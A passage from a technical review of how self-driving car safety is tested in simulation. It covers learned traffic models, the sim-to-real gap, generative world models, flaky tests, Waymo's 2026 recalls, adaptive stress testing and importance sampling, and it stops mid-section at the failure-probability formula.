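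To correct such behaviour, Wang and colleagues trained a second network to rate each possible movement before the simulator chooses one. Adding this network to CAT-K reduced the share of scenes with a collision from 15.7% to 10.8%. In the scene with the empty road, the simulated car kept driving. But the realism score fell from 0.612 to 0.510 in that scene, and from 0.765 to 0.719 overall.

They argue that models score higher by copying incomplete recordings. The argument is convincing for the scene they show, but it may not explain the whole drop. The score for motion alone fell from 0.459 to 0.342, so the corrected cars may also move less like real ones. The second network was trained on labels based on much the same rules that Wang and colleagues later used to count abnormal events, which gives it an advantage in that count.

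### A model that matches the human crash rate

The best evidence in favour of learned traffic comes from the University of Michigan. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, built a model of a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor. Roadside sensors recorded everyone in it, which avoids much of the problem of what a single car can see. They also had videos and police reports of real crashes there. At each step, the simulator does the following:

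1. A neural network proposes the next movements of all the vehicles.
2. Another program checks whether any of these movements would lead to a collision.
3. If so, the simulator usually passes them to a "safety mapping" network, which corrects them. With a small probability, it lets the dangerous movement happen.

Simulated vehicles driven by the network alone would crash far too often, because its training data contain hardly any dangerous situations. The small probability in the last step controls the crash rate. Yan and colleagues set it to fit the recorded rate and types of crash, then simulated about 15,000 hours of traffic. The simulation also reproduced speeds, distances, yielding, near-misses and the severity of crashes.

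*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to whole road networks. Each dangerous behaviour has a trigger, an action and a probability. For example, a driver may fail to brake if a car less than 20 m ahead is moving at least 5 m/s slower. Sun and colleagues adjust the probabilities to match real crash statistics.

Liu and colleagues used this simulator to model Mcity, the university's test track, as an ordinary town. The simulated traffic had 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, about 2% below the 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan's crash records. The mix of crash types and locations was also close to that in Ann Arbor.

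This is a large improvement on a collision every two miles, and it shows that learned traffic does not have to be so unsafe. But the method adjusts the crash rate until it matches the real one, so the agreement does not independently test the model. The results for crash severity and near-misses at the roundabout are stronger evidence, provided that the calibration did not use those data too. For Mcity, Liu and colleagues had no real data to check the simulated traffic density, speeds or waiting times against.

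### Equal crash rates, different reactions

A crash rate depends on both how often dangerous situations arise and how well drivers deal with them. Many combinations give the same rate for human drivers, but the rate can change when a driving system replaces one of those drivers. Here are two invented behaviour models:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard cut-ins per million miles | 100 | 10 |
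| Share in which a human driver crashes | 1% | 10% |
| Human crashes per million miles | 1 | 1 |
| Share in which the driving system crashes | 5% | 5% |
| Driving system's crashes per million miles | 5 | 0.5 |

Both models match the human crash rate exactly, and both would give the same mix of crash types. But the driving system looks five times worse than a human driver in one model and twice as good in the other. Near-miss rates could distinguish the models, since model A has 99 near-misses per million miles and model B has 9. So near-miss data matter more here than a close match in crashes, and the lack of data on ordinary traffic for Mcity is a serious gap.

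Even a model that reproduced near-misses correctly would only show how people deal with one another, and a driving system may behave in ways that people rarely do. In the Michigan tests, Autoware often waited several seconds after a pedestrian had cleared its path. The driver behind might wait, overtake or drive into it, and recordings of human drivers contain few examples from which a model could learn how often each happens. Waymo's recordings are somewhat better because the recording car was one of its own, but they show only how people react to that company's cars.

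Liu and colleagues say that simulating human driving accurately over long periods is a significant challenge. A more direct test of a behaviour model would be to use it to predict a particular driving system's crash rate and compare the prediction with that system's record on the road. The 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study are enough to measure a rate to within about 25%, so such a comparison could easily reveal a tenfold error like the one in the cut-in example. The comparison would not show whether the error came from the simulated drivers or from another part of the simulator.

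## Does a result in the simulator hold for the real car?

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a driving system performs in simulation and on the road. Unrealistic simulated drivers cause part of it. The rest comes from inaccuracies in the simulated sensor data, vehicle dynamics (how the car responds to steering and braking) and timing, and from events that the simulator leaves out.

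Small errors add up quickly. In the cut-in example from the first section, the ego vehicle closes at 10 m/s, reacts after 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs a gap of 13.3 m. Suppose those figures come from a simulator and the real car differs as follows:

| Part of the gap | Invented difference on the road | Extra gap needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor data | Glare delays recognition of the other car by 0.3 s | 3 m |
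| Vehicle dynamics | The brakes deliver 5 m/s² | 1.7 m |
| Timing | The camera and computer add a delay of 0.1 s | 1 m |
| Missing events | The other car drops its load | The formula no longer applies |

Even without the dropped load, the real car needs 19 m. If the gaps follow the bell curve assumed in that example, the failure probability rises from 0.4% to 1.8%.

A tester can measure the braking and the delay on a real car and correct the simulator to match. Sensor data is harder to correct, because a camera image contains millions of values and nobody knows exactly which ones affect a neural network's decision. A tester can add the dropped load to the simulator only if somebody has thought of it.

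### Three ways to produce sensor data

The oldest method uses a game engine, software that draws a three-dimensional scene from stored shapes, surfaces and lights. *LGSVL Simulator* (2020) describes one such program, which can imitate cameras, radar and lidar at the same time and lets a tester place any object anywhere in the scene. But the images contain only what somebody has built into the scene, and the engine simplifies how light behaves. A wet road that reflects headlights, for example, may look quite different in a real camera's images.

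Reconstruction starts from a recorded drive instead. A common version, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the street as many soft coloured blobs. A program adjusts the blobs until the images rendered from the recorded camera positions match the real ones, then renders new images from nearby positions. The result can look very much like the real street, but only close to the original route. If the driving system turns into a side street that the recording car drove past, the recording contains little data about that street. Waymo reports that the images from such methods break down when the simulated route is too different from the recorded one.

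A generative world model is a neural network trained on large amounts of video to generate the next moments of sensor data from the previous moments and the ego vehicle's movements. It can follow the ego vehicle into a side street missing from the recording because it invents whatever the recording lacks, but what it invents may be wrong. *BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found that cars could vanish at complex junctions in a version of OmniDreams, NVIDIA's generative simulator, that received no data about other vehicles' paths. If a car vanishes just before the ego vehicle would have hit it, the driving system passes a test it should have failed.

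### What Waymo has published about its world model

Waymo announced a generative simulator, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. Its engineers started with Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind had trained on a very large and varied set of videos, and trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Waymo says it chose Genie 3 because a model trained only on its own fleet's recordings would be poor at simulating situations the fleet had never met, such as a tornado, an elephant or a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

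Engineers can control a simulation in three ways:

- They can change the ego vehicle's path, to see what would have happened if it had driven on instead of giving way.
- They can change the layout, which covers the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- They can describe the weather, the time of day or a whole scene in words.

The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo expects this method to be the most realistic because the scene really existed. Waymo also says that quality is harder to keep stable in longer simulations, and that a more efficient version of the model helps.

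Waymo illustrated all this with videos but gave no measurements of fidelity. A useful measurement would be how often the driving system's decisions differ between a real recording and a generated copy of the same scene. A realistic video of an elephant doesn't show whether those decisions would match, since a network may react to image details that people never notice.

### What the BirdDreams measurements cover

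BirdDreams, from NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST, comes with more data. Most generative simulators either take the paths of other vehicles as an input or have to learn them from camera video, where cars hide one another. BirdDreams generates two videos together, one from the front camera and one schematic view from above, in which vehicles are simple boxes on a map. It works as follows:

1. The network receives one camera image and generates the matching view from above.
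2. If the tester specifies a path for the ego vehicle, a program shifts and rotates the latest view from above along that path. This shows how the scene would appear to move if everything else stood still.
3. The network uses these shifted pictures as a guide and generates the next stretch of both videos, including how the other vehicles move.
4. The process repeats from the last generated picture.

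The network therefore replaces both the renderer and the behaviour model. Seo and colleagues trained it on about 670 hours of driving. To test how well its videos follow a given path, they used paths that real cars had driven and estimated the camera's movement from the generated video with another program. On 200 clips from an NVIDIA dataset, the average error was 3.8 m, compared with 5.9 m for a version of OmniDreams. On the nuScenes recordings it was 3.4 m, only slightly better than the 3.8 m of an older model, DrivingDojo.

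Estimating a path from video adds some error of its own, but several metres is still a large error for a safety test. If the images lag 3.8 m behind the car's intended position, a pedestrian 10 m ahead looks almost 14 m away, and the driving system may brake too late.

To test how other vehicles react, Seo and colleagues gave BirdDreams and OmniDreams the same starting image, the same roads and an ego path that differed from the recording. They showed pairs of the resulting videos to 25 people, who made 375 comparisons. The participants found the other vehicles more realistic in BirdDreams in 57% of comparisons and in OmniDreams in 24%, and saw no difference in the rest. They also marked what was wrong with the video they rejected:

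| Fault, as a share of all comparisons | BirdDreams | OmniDreams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible motion, such as cars passing through objects | 9% | 27% |
| Unnatural driving, such as driving against traffic | 6% | 24% |
| No suitable reaction to another vehicle | 11% | 19% |

Participants marked faults only in the model that lost a comparison, so these shares depend on how often each model lost. BirdDreams lost 24% of its comparisons, and participants marked a missing reaction in nearly half of those losses, compared with a third of OmniDreams's losses. BirdDreams is clearly the better of the two, but missing reactions are still its most common fault, and a closed-loop test depends on reactions.

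The view from above also reaches less than 35 m ahead, which a car at 30 m/s covers in 1.2 seconds. On a motorway, the network has to predict most of the traffic ahead from the camera video alone.

From the same starting image and ego path, BirdDreams can produce a crash with one random seed and no crash with another. As with any behaviour model, the share of crashes is a poor estimate of the real crash risk unless the model generates each possible future about as often as it occurs on the road. Seo and colleagues did not measure how well these frequencies match, and they did not run a driving system in closed loop with BirdDreams. Their other scores compare the general look of generated and real videos, so one missing pedestrian would hardly change them.

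### When the same test gives a different result

Some simulators can produce different histories s from the same disturbance x, although the notation s = f(x) assumes only one. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) repeated tests in CARLA, an open-source simulator built on a game engine, with the same starting conditions and sequence of events, and the results still varied significantly. Testers call a test "flaky" if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed.

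Estimates of how common flakiness is vary widely. Osikowicz and colleagues found that about a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). They attributed this to unintended randomness in the simulator, including bugs and the rendering engine. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that only 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on what counted as a failure, and discarded them. Discarding flaky tests is convenient when building a dataset but risky when testing safety, because it probably removes many of the most informative tests. A tiny variation is most likely to change the result of a run that is already close to a crash.

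*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) explains that the physics calculations, the rendering and programs running at the same time can all cause the variation. If one program sometimes finishes a few milliseconds later, the driving system may receive an image one step late. In principle that delay belongs in x, but the tester can't set it.

A single run is weak evidence when the same scenario can end differently each time. Suppose a scenario ends in a crash 30% of the time. An engineer who changes the software and sees one pass has learned little, because the old version would also have passed 70% of the time. Even with no improvement, the software would pass five runs in a row 17% of the time and nine in a row 4% of the time.

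Random variation in the simulator's delays doesn't harm an estimate of the failure probability if the delays vary as they do in the real car. On a busy server that also runs other tests, they may well vary differently.

Different simulators can also give different results for the same test. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) therefore proposes running each test in two simulators and trusting the results that match. If each simulator independently produced a false crash in 10% of tests, both would do so in only 1%. But simulators often share simplifications. If neither models ice, the car will stop in time in both, but this is no evidence that the real car would stop in time on an icy road. Requiring matching results also discards any real failure that only the better simulator can reproduce.

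### Repeating simulated tests on a track

The most direct check is to repeat simulated tests with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this at GoMentum Station, a test site in California, for *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They scanned part of the site with lidar and cameras and used the data to build a copy of it for the LGSVL simulator, including every bump and crack in the road surface.

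In their scenario, the ego vehicle turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The disturbance x consisted of three numbers: when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. A search program tried many combinations and sorted them into safe and unsafe. Fremont and colleagues then chose representative cases from both groups and repeated them on the track with the real car and a pedestrian dummy.

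Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and the car hit the dummy in at least one run. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. The smallest counts that give these percentages are 5 out of 8 and 14 out of 15. If those were the actual counts, the 95% confidence interval for the 62.5% figure would run from about 24% to 91%.

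The car and the pedestrian followed similarly shaped paths in simulation and on the track, but measures such as the smallest distance between them differed. Repeated simulations of the same case also differed, but by less. LGSVL's physics is deterministic, and Fremont and colleagues attribute this smaller variation to the driving software.

The experiment shows that simulation is a good way to choose track tests, since most of the suspected failures were real. It gives less evidence about how often a simulator misses a failure, which matters more when crashes are rare. Suppose a simulator reports 10 crashes in a million runs. If only one in 100,000 of the runs that passed would have been a crash on the road, the simulator has missed about 10 more. To show that the rate of missed crashes is no higher than that, testers would have to repeat 300,000 of the passed runs on the track without a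 crash, by the 3/p rule from the section on sampling.

### Correcting simulated averages with real drives

A simulator with known errors can still reduce the amount of real driving that a tester needs. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with a standard statistical method called control variates. The tester needs n real drives, a simulation of each of those drives, and k further simulations of situations from the same kind of traffic. The estimate is

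real average − β × (simulated average of the same drives − simulated average of the further situations)

where β is a number that depends on how closely the two kinds of result move together.

Suppose a car keeps an average distance of 10 m from other vehicles in 100 real drives. In simulations of those drives the average is 9 m, so the simulator underestimates the distance by 1 m. In 10,000 further simulations the average is 8 m, which suggests that the 100 real drives happened to be easier than usual. With β = 1, the corrected estimate is 10 − (9 − 8) = 9 m, and the simulator's constant error of 1 m cancels out in the subtraction.

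With the best β, the variance of the estimate is the variance from real drives alone multiplied by

1 − ρ²·k/(n + k)

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. If ρ is close to 1 and k is large, little variance remains. If ρ is zero, the simulations add nothing.

Luo and colleagues tested this with an NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. For junctions, they combined 138 real drives and their matching simulations with 781 further simulations. This reduced the variance of their estimate of the average closest distance to another vehicle by 82.9%. Without simulation, the same precision would have required 807 real drives. The correlation between simulation and reality was above 0.9, which is also decent evidence of the simulator's fidelity, although a high correlation is easier to reach if the simulated car stays close to its recorded route. For a four-legged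 robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the variance fell by less than 1%.

The method assumes that the real drives and the further simulations are both random samples of the traffic in which the car will operate. If a behaviour model generates the further situations and produces too few hard cut-ins, the correction does not remove the resulting error from the estimate, because it compares real and simulated results only for the n real drives. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) chooses the settings for its real trials at random from a larger set, which is easier with a robot arm than with a car in traffic.

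Luo and colleagues also point out that their method estimates averages and may miss rare, severe outcomes. Even under generous assumptions, measuring death rates would still require a lot of real driving. Suppose 90% of fatal crashes on the road were also fatal in the matching simulation, and 90% of fatal crashes in simulation were also fatal on the road. The correlation would then be about 0.9. With unlimited simulation, measuring the human death rate to within 20% would take about 1.7 billion real miles, which is 19% of the 8.8 billion needed without simulation. If the real drives contain no deaths, they can't be used to choose β.

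A company may not have a matching simulation for every real drive. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) does not require one. It trains a neural network to predict the real result from whatever data exists, including data from simulations, other cities and older versions of the driving system. The estimate is the average prediction over many real situations, corrected by the average prediction error in a smaller number of real tests. Even if the predictions are poor, the estimate is correct on average, provided that the network was not trained on those tests and that the situations and the tests are both representative of the intended traffic.

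This partly solves the problem that a software update resets the count of test miles. Results from older versions can improve the predictions, but the tester still needs new real tests to measure the prediction error. The variance fell by up to 38.4%, about the same reduction as running 60% more real tests would give.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

Waymo's recalls in 2026 show what kinds of failure can remain in a system tested heavily in simulation. On April 20, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo had no final fix yet, so it used maps and weather rules to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood.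 In May it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, SFist (2026) reported.

In this case the car had detected the water but wrongly kept going. Waymo had shown a simulated flood in its announcement two months earlier, so its simulator could render one. But exposing this failure also requires either simulated physics that include how a car loses grip in deep water or a safety property that forbids driving into it. If the simulator uses dry-road physics and the safety property is "no collision", a car that drives slowly through a flood passes the test.

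The second group of failures involved motorway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said these seven may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. It began installing new software on June 16 and resumed motorway driving on June 25.

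The problem came back in eight incidents with closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to the new recall documents reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Nobody was hurt. California barred Waymo from its motorways from November 11 because of "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrections, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then stopped using motorways across the country and recalled 4,488 vehicles, again without a final fix.

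NHTSA is also investigating whether another Waymo software update, from late 2025, failed to stop the company's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Neither the recall reports nor the news coverage says what Waymo had simulated, so we can't conclude that simulation missed the failures. Waymo may never have simulated such closures, or its cars may have passed in simulation, or it may have known about the risk and judged it acceptable. The autumn incidents may also have had a different cause from those in spring. But Waymo considered the June software good enough to return to motorways, and whatever tests it relied on did not predict that its cars would be entering closed lanes again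 about three months later.

Twelve of the 13 events in the first construction recall happened on two days. If one car mishandles a closure, the next car with the same software is likely to mishandle it too. These events are therefore not independent, but the formulas for crash-free miles and for combined estimates assume independence. To estimate how often a car will enter a closed lane, a tester has to count the different closures the car has met, because miles on open motorway don't show how it handles closures.

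## Can directed search find failures that random runs miss?

In falsification, the search for a counterexample, the tester uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next disturbance instead of drawing it at random. The tester defines a score that falls as a run becomes more dangerous, such as robustness or the miss distance (the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and any other road user). An optimisation program then searches for the disturbance with the lowest score.

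In the cut-in from the first section, the cost could be the gap minus the distance the ego vehicle needs, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s². A simple search might go like this:

| Run | Gap | Closing speed | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 m | 4 m/s | 36.7 m |
| 2 | 40 m | 8 m/s | 30.7 m |
| 3 | 20 m | 8 m/s | 10.7 m |
| 4 | 20 m | 12 m/s | 2.0 m |
| 5 | 20 m | 13 m/s | −0.6 m (collision) |

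Every step in this example reduces the miss distance, but in a real simulator the search can get stuck. A car driving right alongside the ego vehicle already has a small miss distance. To cut in, it must first pull ahead, which increases that distance. Simulated annealing, one of the methods that Corso and colleagues survey, therefore sometimes accepts a disturbance that increases the miss distance, with probability exp(−β × increase). With β = 1 per metre, it accepts an increase of 1 m 37% of the time. The tester usually raises β during the search, so the search explores widely at first and accepts fewer increases later. Other methods choose the next run using a fast approximation fitted to the earlier runs.

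### Looking for likely failures

Finding any crash at all is of little use, because another driver can always force one. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, compared several ways of disturbing another car while the ego vehicle turned left. They had no traffic data on how often each disturbance occurs, so they assumed that larger ones were rarer. Under that assumption, 0.8% of runs ended in a crash. When they made all seven possible disturbances equally common, the share rose to 5%, but the crashes became far-fetched, as the typical probability of what the other car did at each time step fell from about 73% to 0.5%. Their method, which works backwards from crashes, produced a crash in 16.7% of runs, with a typical probability of about 52%.

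Adaptive stress testing (AST) includes likelihood in the search. Engineers first used it on a prototype of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the results contributed to that system's certification. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Here the agent controls everything except the car:

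1. The agent receives the state of the scene, meaning the pedestrian's position and speed relative to the car.
2. It chooses a disturbance, which consists of six numbers per pedestrian: two for acceleration and four for errors in the position and speed that the car measures.
3. The simulator moves the pedestrian, and the car reacts to the faulty measurements.
4. The agent loses a little reward, and the more unusual the disturbance, the more it loses.
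5. The run ends at a collision, which costs nothing more, or at the time limit, which costs 10,000 points plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian.

After each batch of runs, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to lose less reward. Because of the distance term, a near miss scores better than a wide one. In many versions, the penalty in step 4 is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. The sum of these logarithms is the logarithm of the probabilities' product, so among runs that end in a collision, the one with the highest reward is the most likely.

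Koren and colleagues found collisions in all three of their scenarios. The pedestrian was to blame in two of them. The third exposed a fault in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped onto the road.

### Sampling many failures

AST tends to find one good way to cause a crash and repeat it. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, try to reproduce the whole range of failures, each about as often as it would occur. Their method, DiFS, uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, which turns random noise into a realistic sample in small steps. It works as follows:

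1. Draw disturbances from the probability model p(x), run them and record the robustness of each run.
2. Keep the least safe runs, for example the worst 30%.
3. Train the diffusion model on them, so that it can generate disturbances for a requested level of robustness.
4. Request disturbances between the current level and an actual failure, run them, and add the results to the data.
5. Lower the threshold and repeat from step 3 until it reaches the failure level.

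One test used a simulated lunar lander that has noisy measurements and misses its landing pad about once in 1.8 million runs. Collecting 1,000 failures by random sampling, for comparison, took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. After training, 91% of AST's runs failed, compared with 67% for DiFS. AST produced failures more often but found a much narrower range of them. Its failures resembled only 3% of the 1,000 random ones, compared with 88% for DiFS.

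### A commercial truck planner

Most such experiments used simple driving programs, but in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial planner from Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. The team came from Stanford University and Torc, which helped fund the work.

In their scenario, a car cuts in ahead of the truck on a motorway. At every time step, the disturbance adds an error to the truck's estimate of the nearest vehicle's position. The planner is a black box that receives these false positions and returns control commands. The Intelligent Driver Model, the simple car-following formula from the section on behaviour models, crashed in 40.1% of random runs, while the commercial planner did not crash in any of its 2,000 random runs.

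| | Random runs | AST | DiFS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training runs | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Evaluation runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the noise | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.02 | $0.52 |

Directed search found collisions that random runs missed. AST first had to be tuned, with 300 runs in each of 15 configurations, but even counting those 4,500 runs, it was far more efficient than random sampling.

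The two methods found very different collisions. If the logarithms are natural, the difference of about 1,380 in log-probability makes AST's noise roughly 10⁵⁹⁹ times less likely than the other method's, though the comparison is rough because longer runs add more terms to the sum. Much of this difference comes from the reward, which deducted 5,000 points for a run without a collision, plus 1,000 per metre of miss distance. Ordinary noise with a log-probability of −1,500 and a miss of 2 m therefore scores −8,500, while a collision caused by much stranger noise scores −2,870. The agent does best by making a collision almost certain, even if that takes extreme noise. In the tuning runs, lowering the fixed penalty from 10,000 to 1,000 made the noise much more likely but reduced the collision rate from 96% to 72%.

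DiFS starts from ordinary noise and moves away from it gradually, so most of its runs still end safely. It was also trained on only 1,000 runs here, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 in the experiments by Delecki and colleagues. More training might well have raised the 3.1%.

Warner and colleagues also describe the DiFS failures as more varied. The lunar lander results make that plausible, but the truck experiment gives little direct evidence because it analyzes failure patterns in detail only for AST. That analysis sorted 300 AST collisions into three groups by shared patterns in their noise. Replaying a typical noise pattern from each group caused collisions again in every scenario tested, so engineers can investigate a few reproducible faults instead of hundreds of recordings.

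### Whose fault were the nine collisions?

DiFS produced nine collisions in its 300 evaluation runs. Warner and colleagues classify four as unavoidable, because at some point the truck would have had to brake harder than its maximum of 7 m/s². They count the other five as planner failures.

This test favors the planner. The required deceleration rises steeply as the gap shrinks, so it can also exceed the limit when the truck reacts too late. On average, the required braking passed 7 m/s² only 0.23 s before impact, whereas the time to collision had fallen below 1.5 s about two seconds earlier. Earlier braking may therefore have prevented some of the four "unavoidable" collisions. Replaying them with a careful reference driver, as Xiao and colleagues did with their crashes, would be a better test.

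The five planner failures also depend on the noise, because the planner acted on false positions. Whether it should have handled them depends on whether a real sensor could produce such errors.

### Is the assumed noise an upper bound?

Warner and colleagues did not measure the truck's sensors. They assumed that the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviations in metres of

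σ_x = 0.02x + 1 along the road and σ_y = 0.00625y + 0.2 across it,

where x and y are the distances to the other vehicle in each direction. For a car 50 m ahead in the same lane, that is 2 m along the road and 0.2 m across it.

They treat the assumed sensor errors as an upper bound that any acceptable sensor must stay within. They argue that the real truck should then be at least as safe as the simulated one, because its sensors' errors are no larger. This also means they don't have to measure each sensor's noise.

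I don't think the argument holds in general, because how long errors last matters as well as their size. The score adds up a separate log-probability for each time step, which treats the errors as independent, but real errors persist. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) point out in *PEM* that a detector can lose an object for a while, and that one long gap may be more dangerous than several short ones.

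Suppose the truck receives ten positions a second and crashes if the other car appears at least one assumed standard deviation too far away for two seconds. If the errors are independent, the chance of 20 such errors in a row is about 10⁻¹⁶. For a sensor with half the standard deviation, but whose error stays constant for those two seconds, the chance is 2.3%. This second sensor meets the requirement on error size but is far more dangerous. Steady errors also caused the failures that DiFS found in the lunar lander test, where the measured position and angle were off by constant amounts.

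The assumed noise also never causes the system to fail to detect the other vehicle. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) treats missed detections and measurement noise as separate errors that both have a major effect on safety. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) represents missed detections as a two-state chain, so a tester can make a missed object likely to stay missed. Adding such a chain to the truck experiment would be a reasonable next step.

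Even a valid upper bound on sensor noise would be of limited use here. If the truck were safe under exaggerated noise, it would also be safe under milder noise. But the search found collisions, and they might not happen with a real sensor. They are best treated as suspected faults and checked against recorded sensor errors.

### When a search finds nothing

A single counterexample refutes the claim that no permitted disturbance causes a collision in the simulator. If the disturbance is realistic and the simulator is accurate, the counterexample also refutes that claim for the real vehicle.

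A search that finds no failures does not by itself show that the system has none, because the search may have been bad. When Warner and colleagues tuned AST, one learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the agent) produced collisions in 96% of runs, and two others in 3%. With a more robust planner, a poor learning rate could easily have produced none. The reward can also steer the agent away from failures. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, explain that an agent rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never cause a crash. They used Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to promising situations from earlier runs and explores from there, and found failures in pedestrian scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve.

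A tester needs a coverage argument to conclude anything from a lack of failures. Corso and colleagues describe one measure of coverage, dispersion, which is the radius of the largest region of disturbances that contains no tested point. A small enough dispersion would rule out failures, but this is the covering argument from the section on sampling, which needs a known L and far too many runs. A tester can instead measure how much of the space of traffic situations the runs have reached, and stop when new runs add little. That is practical, but coverage can also stop growing because the search is stuck.

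By the 3/p rule, the 2,000 random runs without a collision give 95% confidence that the planner crashes in less than 0.15% of such cut-ins under the assumed noise. The same number of AST runs without a collision would not support this bound, because the agent did not draw them from p(x). For the same reason, neither 94.6% nor 3.1% is a crash probability, though importance sampling can estimate a crash probability from some searches by reweighting their results.

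### Far-fetched and repetitive failures

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, used AST to find 25 failures in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped. When they added a reward for paths unlike those already found, AST found four failures in which a car didn't brake enough for a pedestrian, six in which one car got too close to the other, and 15 that were still the fault of a pedestrian.

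In a separate test, a collision counted only if the car had already broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. This excluded crashes in which the car had behaved properly throughout, but it made the results depend on the disputed parameters of those rules.

A search can also produce motion that no real car could perform. Xiao and colleagues checked the paths of the attacking cars against limits on acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). Paths from STRIVE, an earlier program that provokes crashes, broke at least one limit in 36% of time steps, compared with 0.04% for their own program, CARS. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) warns that a search guided only by outcomes may exploit loopholes in the simulator. It proposes first analysing what the driving network was attending to when it failed, then designing new scenarios around the weakness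 this reveals.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, penalise departures from ordinary traffic directly. They start with a diffusion model trained on recorded traffic and steer a few selected cars towards a crash. In simplified form, the search minimises

danger cost + λ × KL(steered traffic ‖ ordinary traffic)

The danger cost falls as a crash gets closer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the steered traffic has the same probabilities as the ordinary traffic and grows as the probabilities move apart. A larger λ keeps the cars closer to normal driving. Other terms discourage physically impossible motion and traffic violations.

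| Method, on nuScenes recordings | Runs with a collision | Realism score (higher is better) | Runs in which a vehicle left the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTG (traffic simulation with mild guidance) | 1.2% | 0.80 | 0.20% |
| STRIVE | 51.3% | 0.61 | 3.31% |
| Guo and colleagues | 60.3% | 0.74 | 0.14% |

The method found more collisions than STRIVE, and its traffic was more realistic. Requiring realism can still lower the collision rate. In a separate comparison, steering towards danger caused collisions in 88% of runs without the terms for physics and traffic rules, and in 51% with them.

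These results come from simple driving programs, so they don't show how well the method would work on a commercial planner. The realism score compares only overall statistics of motion, such as speeds and accelerations, so it doesn't indicate whether a careful driver would have avoided the crash.

The penalty also depends on the model of ordinary traffic. If the recordings contain no wrong-way drivers, the model will assign them an extremely low probability, and a search with a large λ will avoid tests that include them, even though wrong-way drivers exist.

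## Can crash probabilities be estimated from far fewer runs?

Importance sampling estimates a crash probability from runs designed to make crashes common. The tester draws dangerous disturbances more often than they occur in traffic, then counts each crash as a fraction of a crash to compensate. A few hundred runs can replace millions if the tester knows which disturbances cause crashes. If the tester overlooks some of them, the estimate is usually too low, and its error bar may not reflect the omission.

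### Reweighting the crashes

The failure probability is the total probability of all disturbances x that violate the safety property:

P_fail = ∫ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ}·p(x) dx

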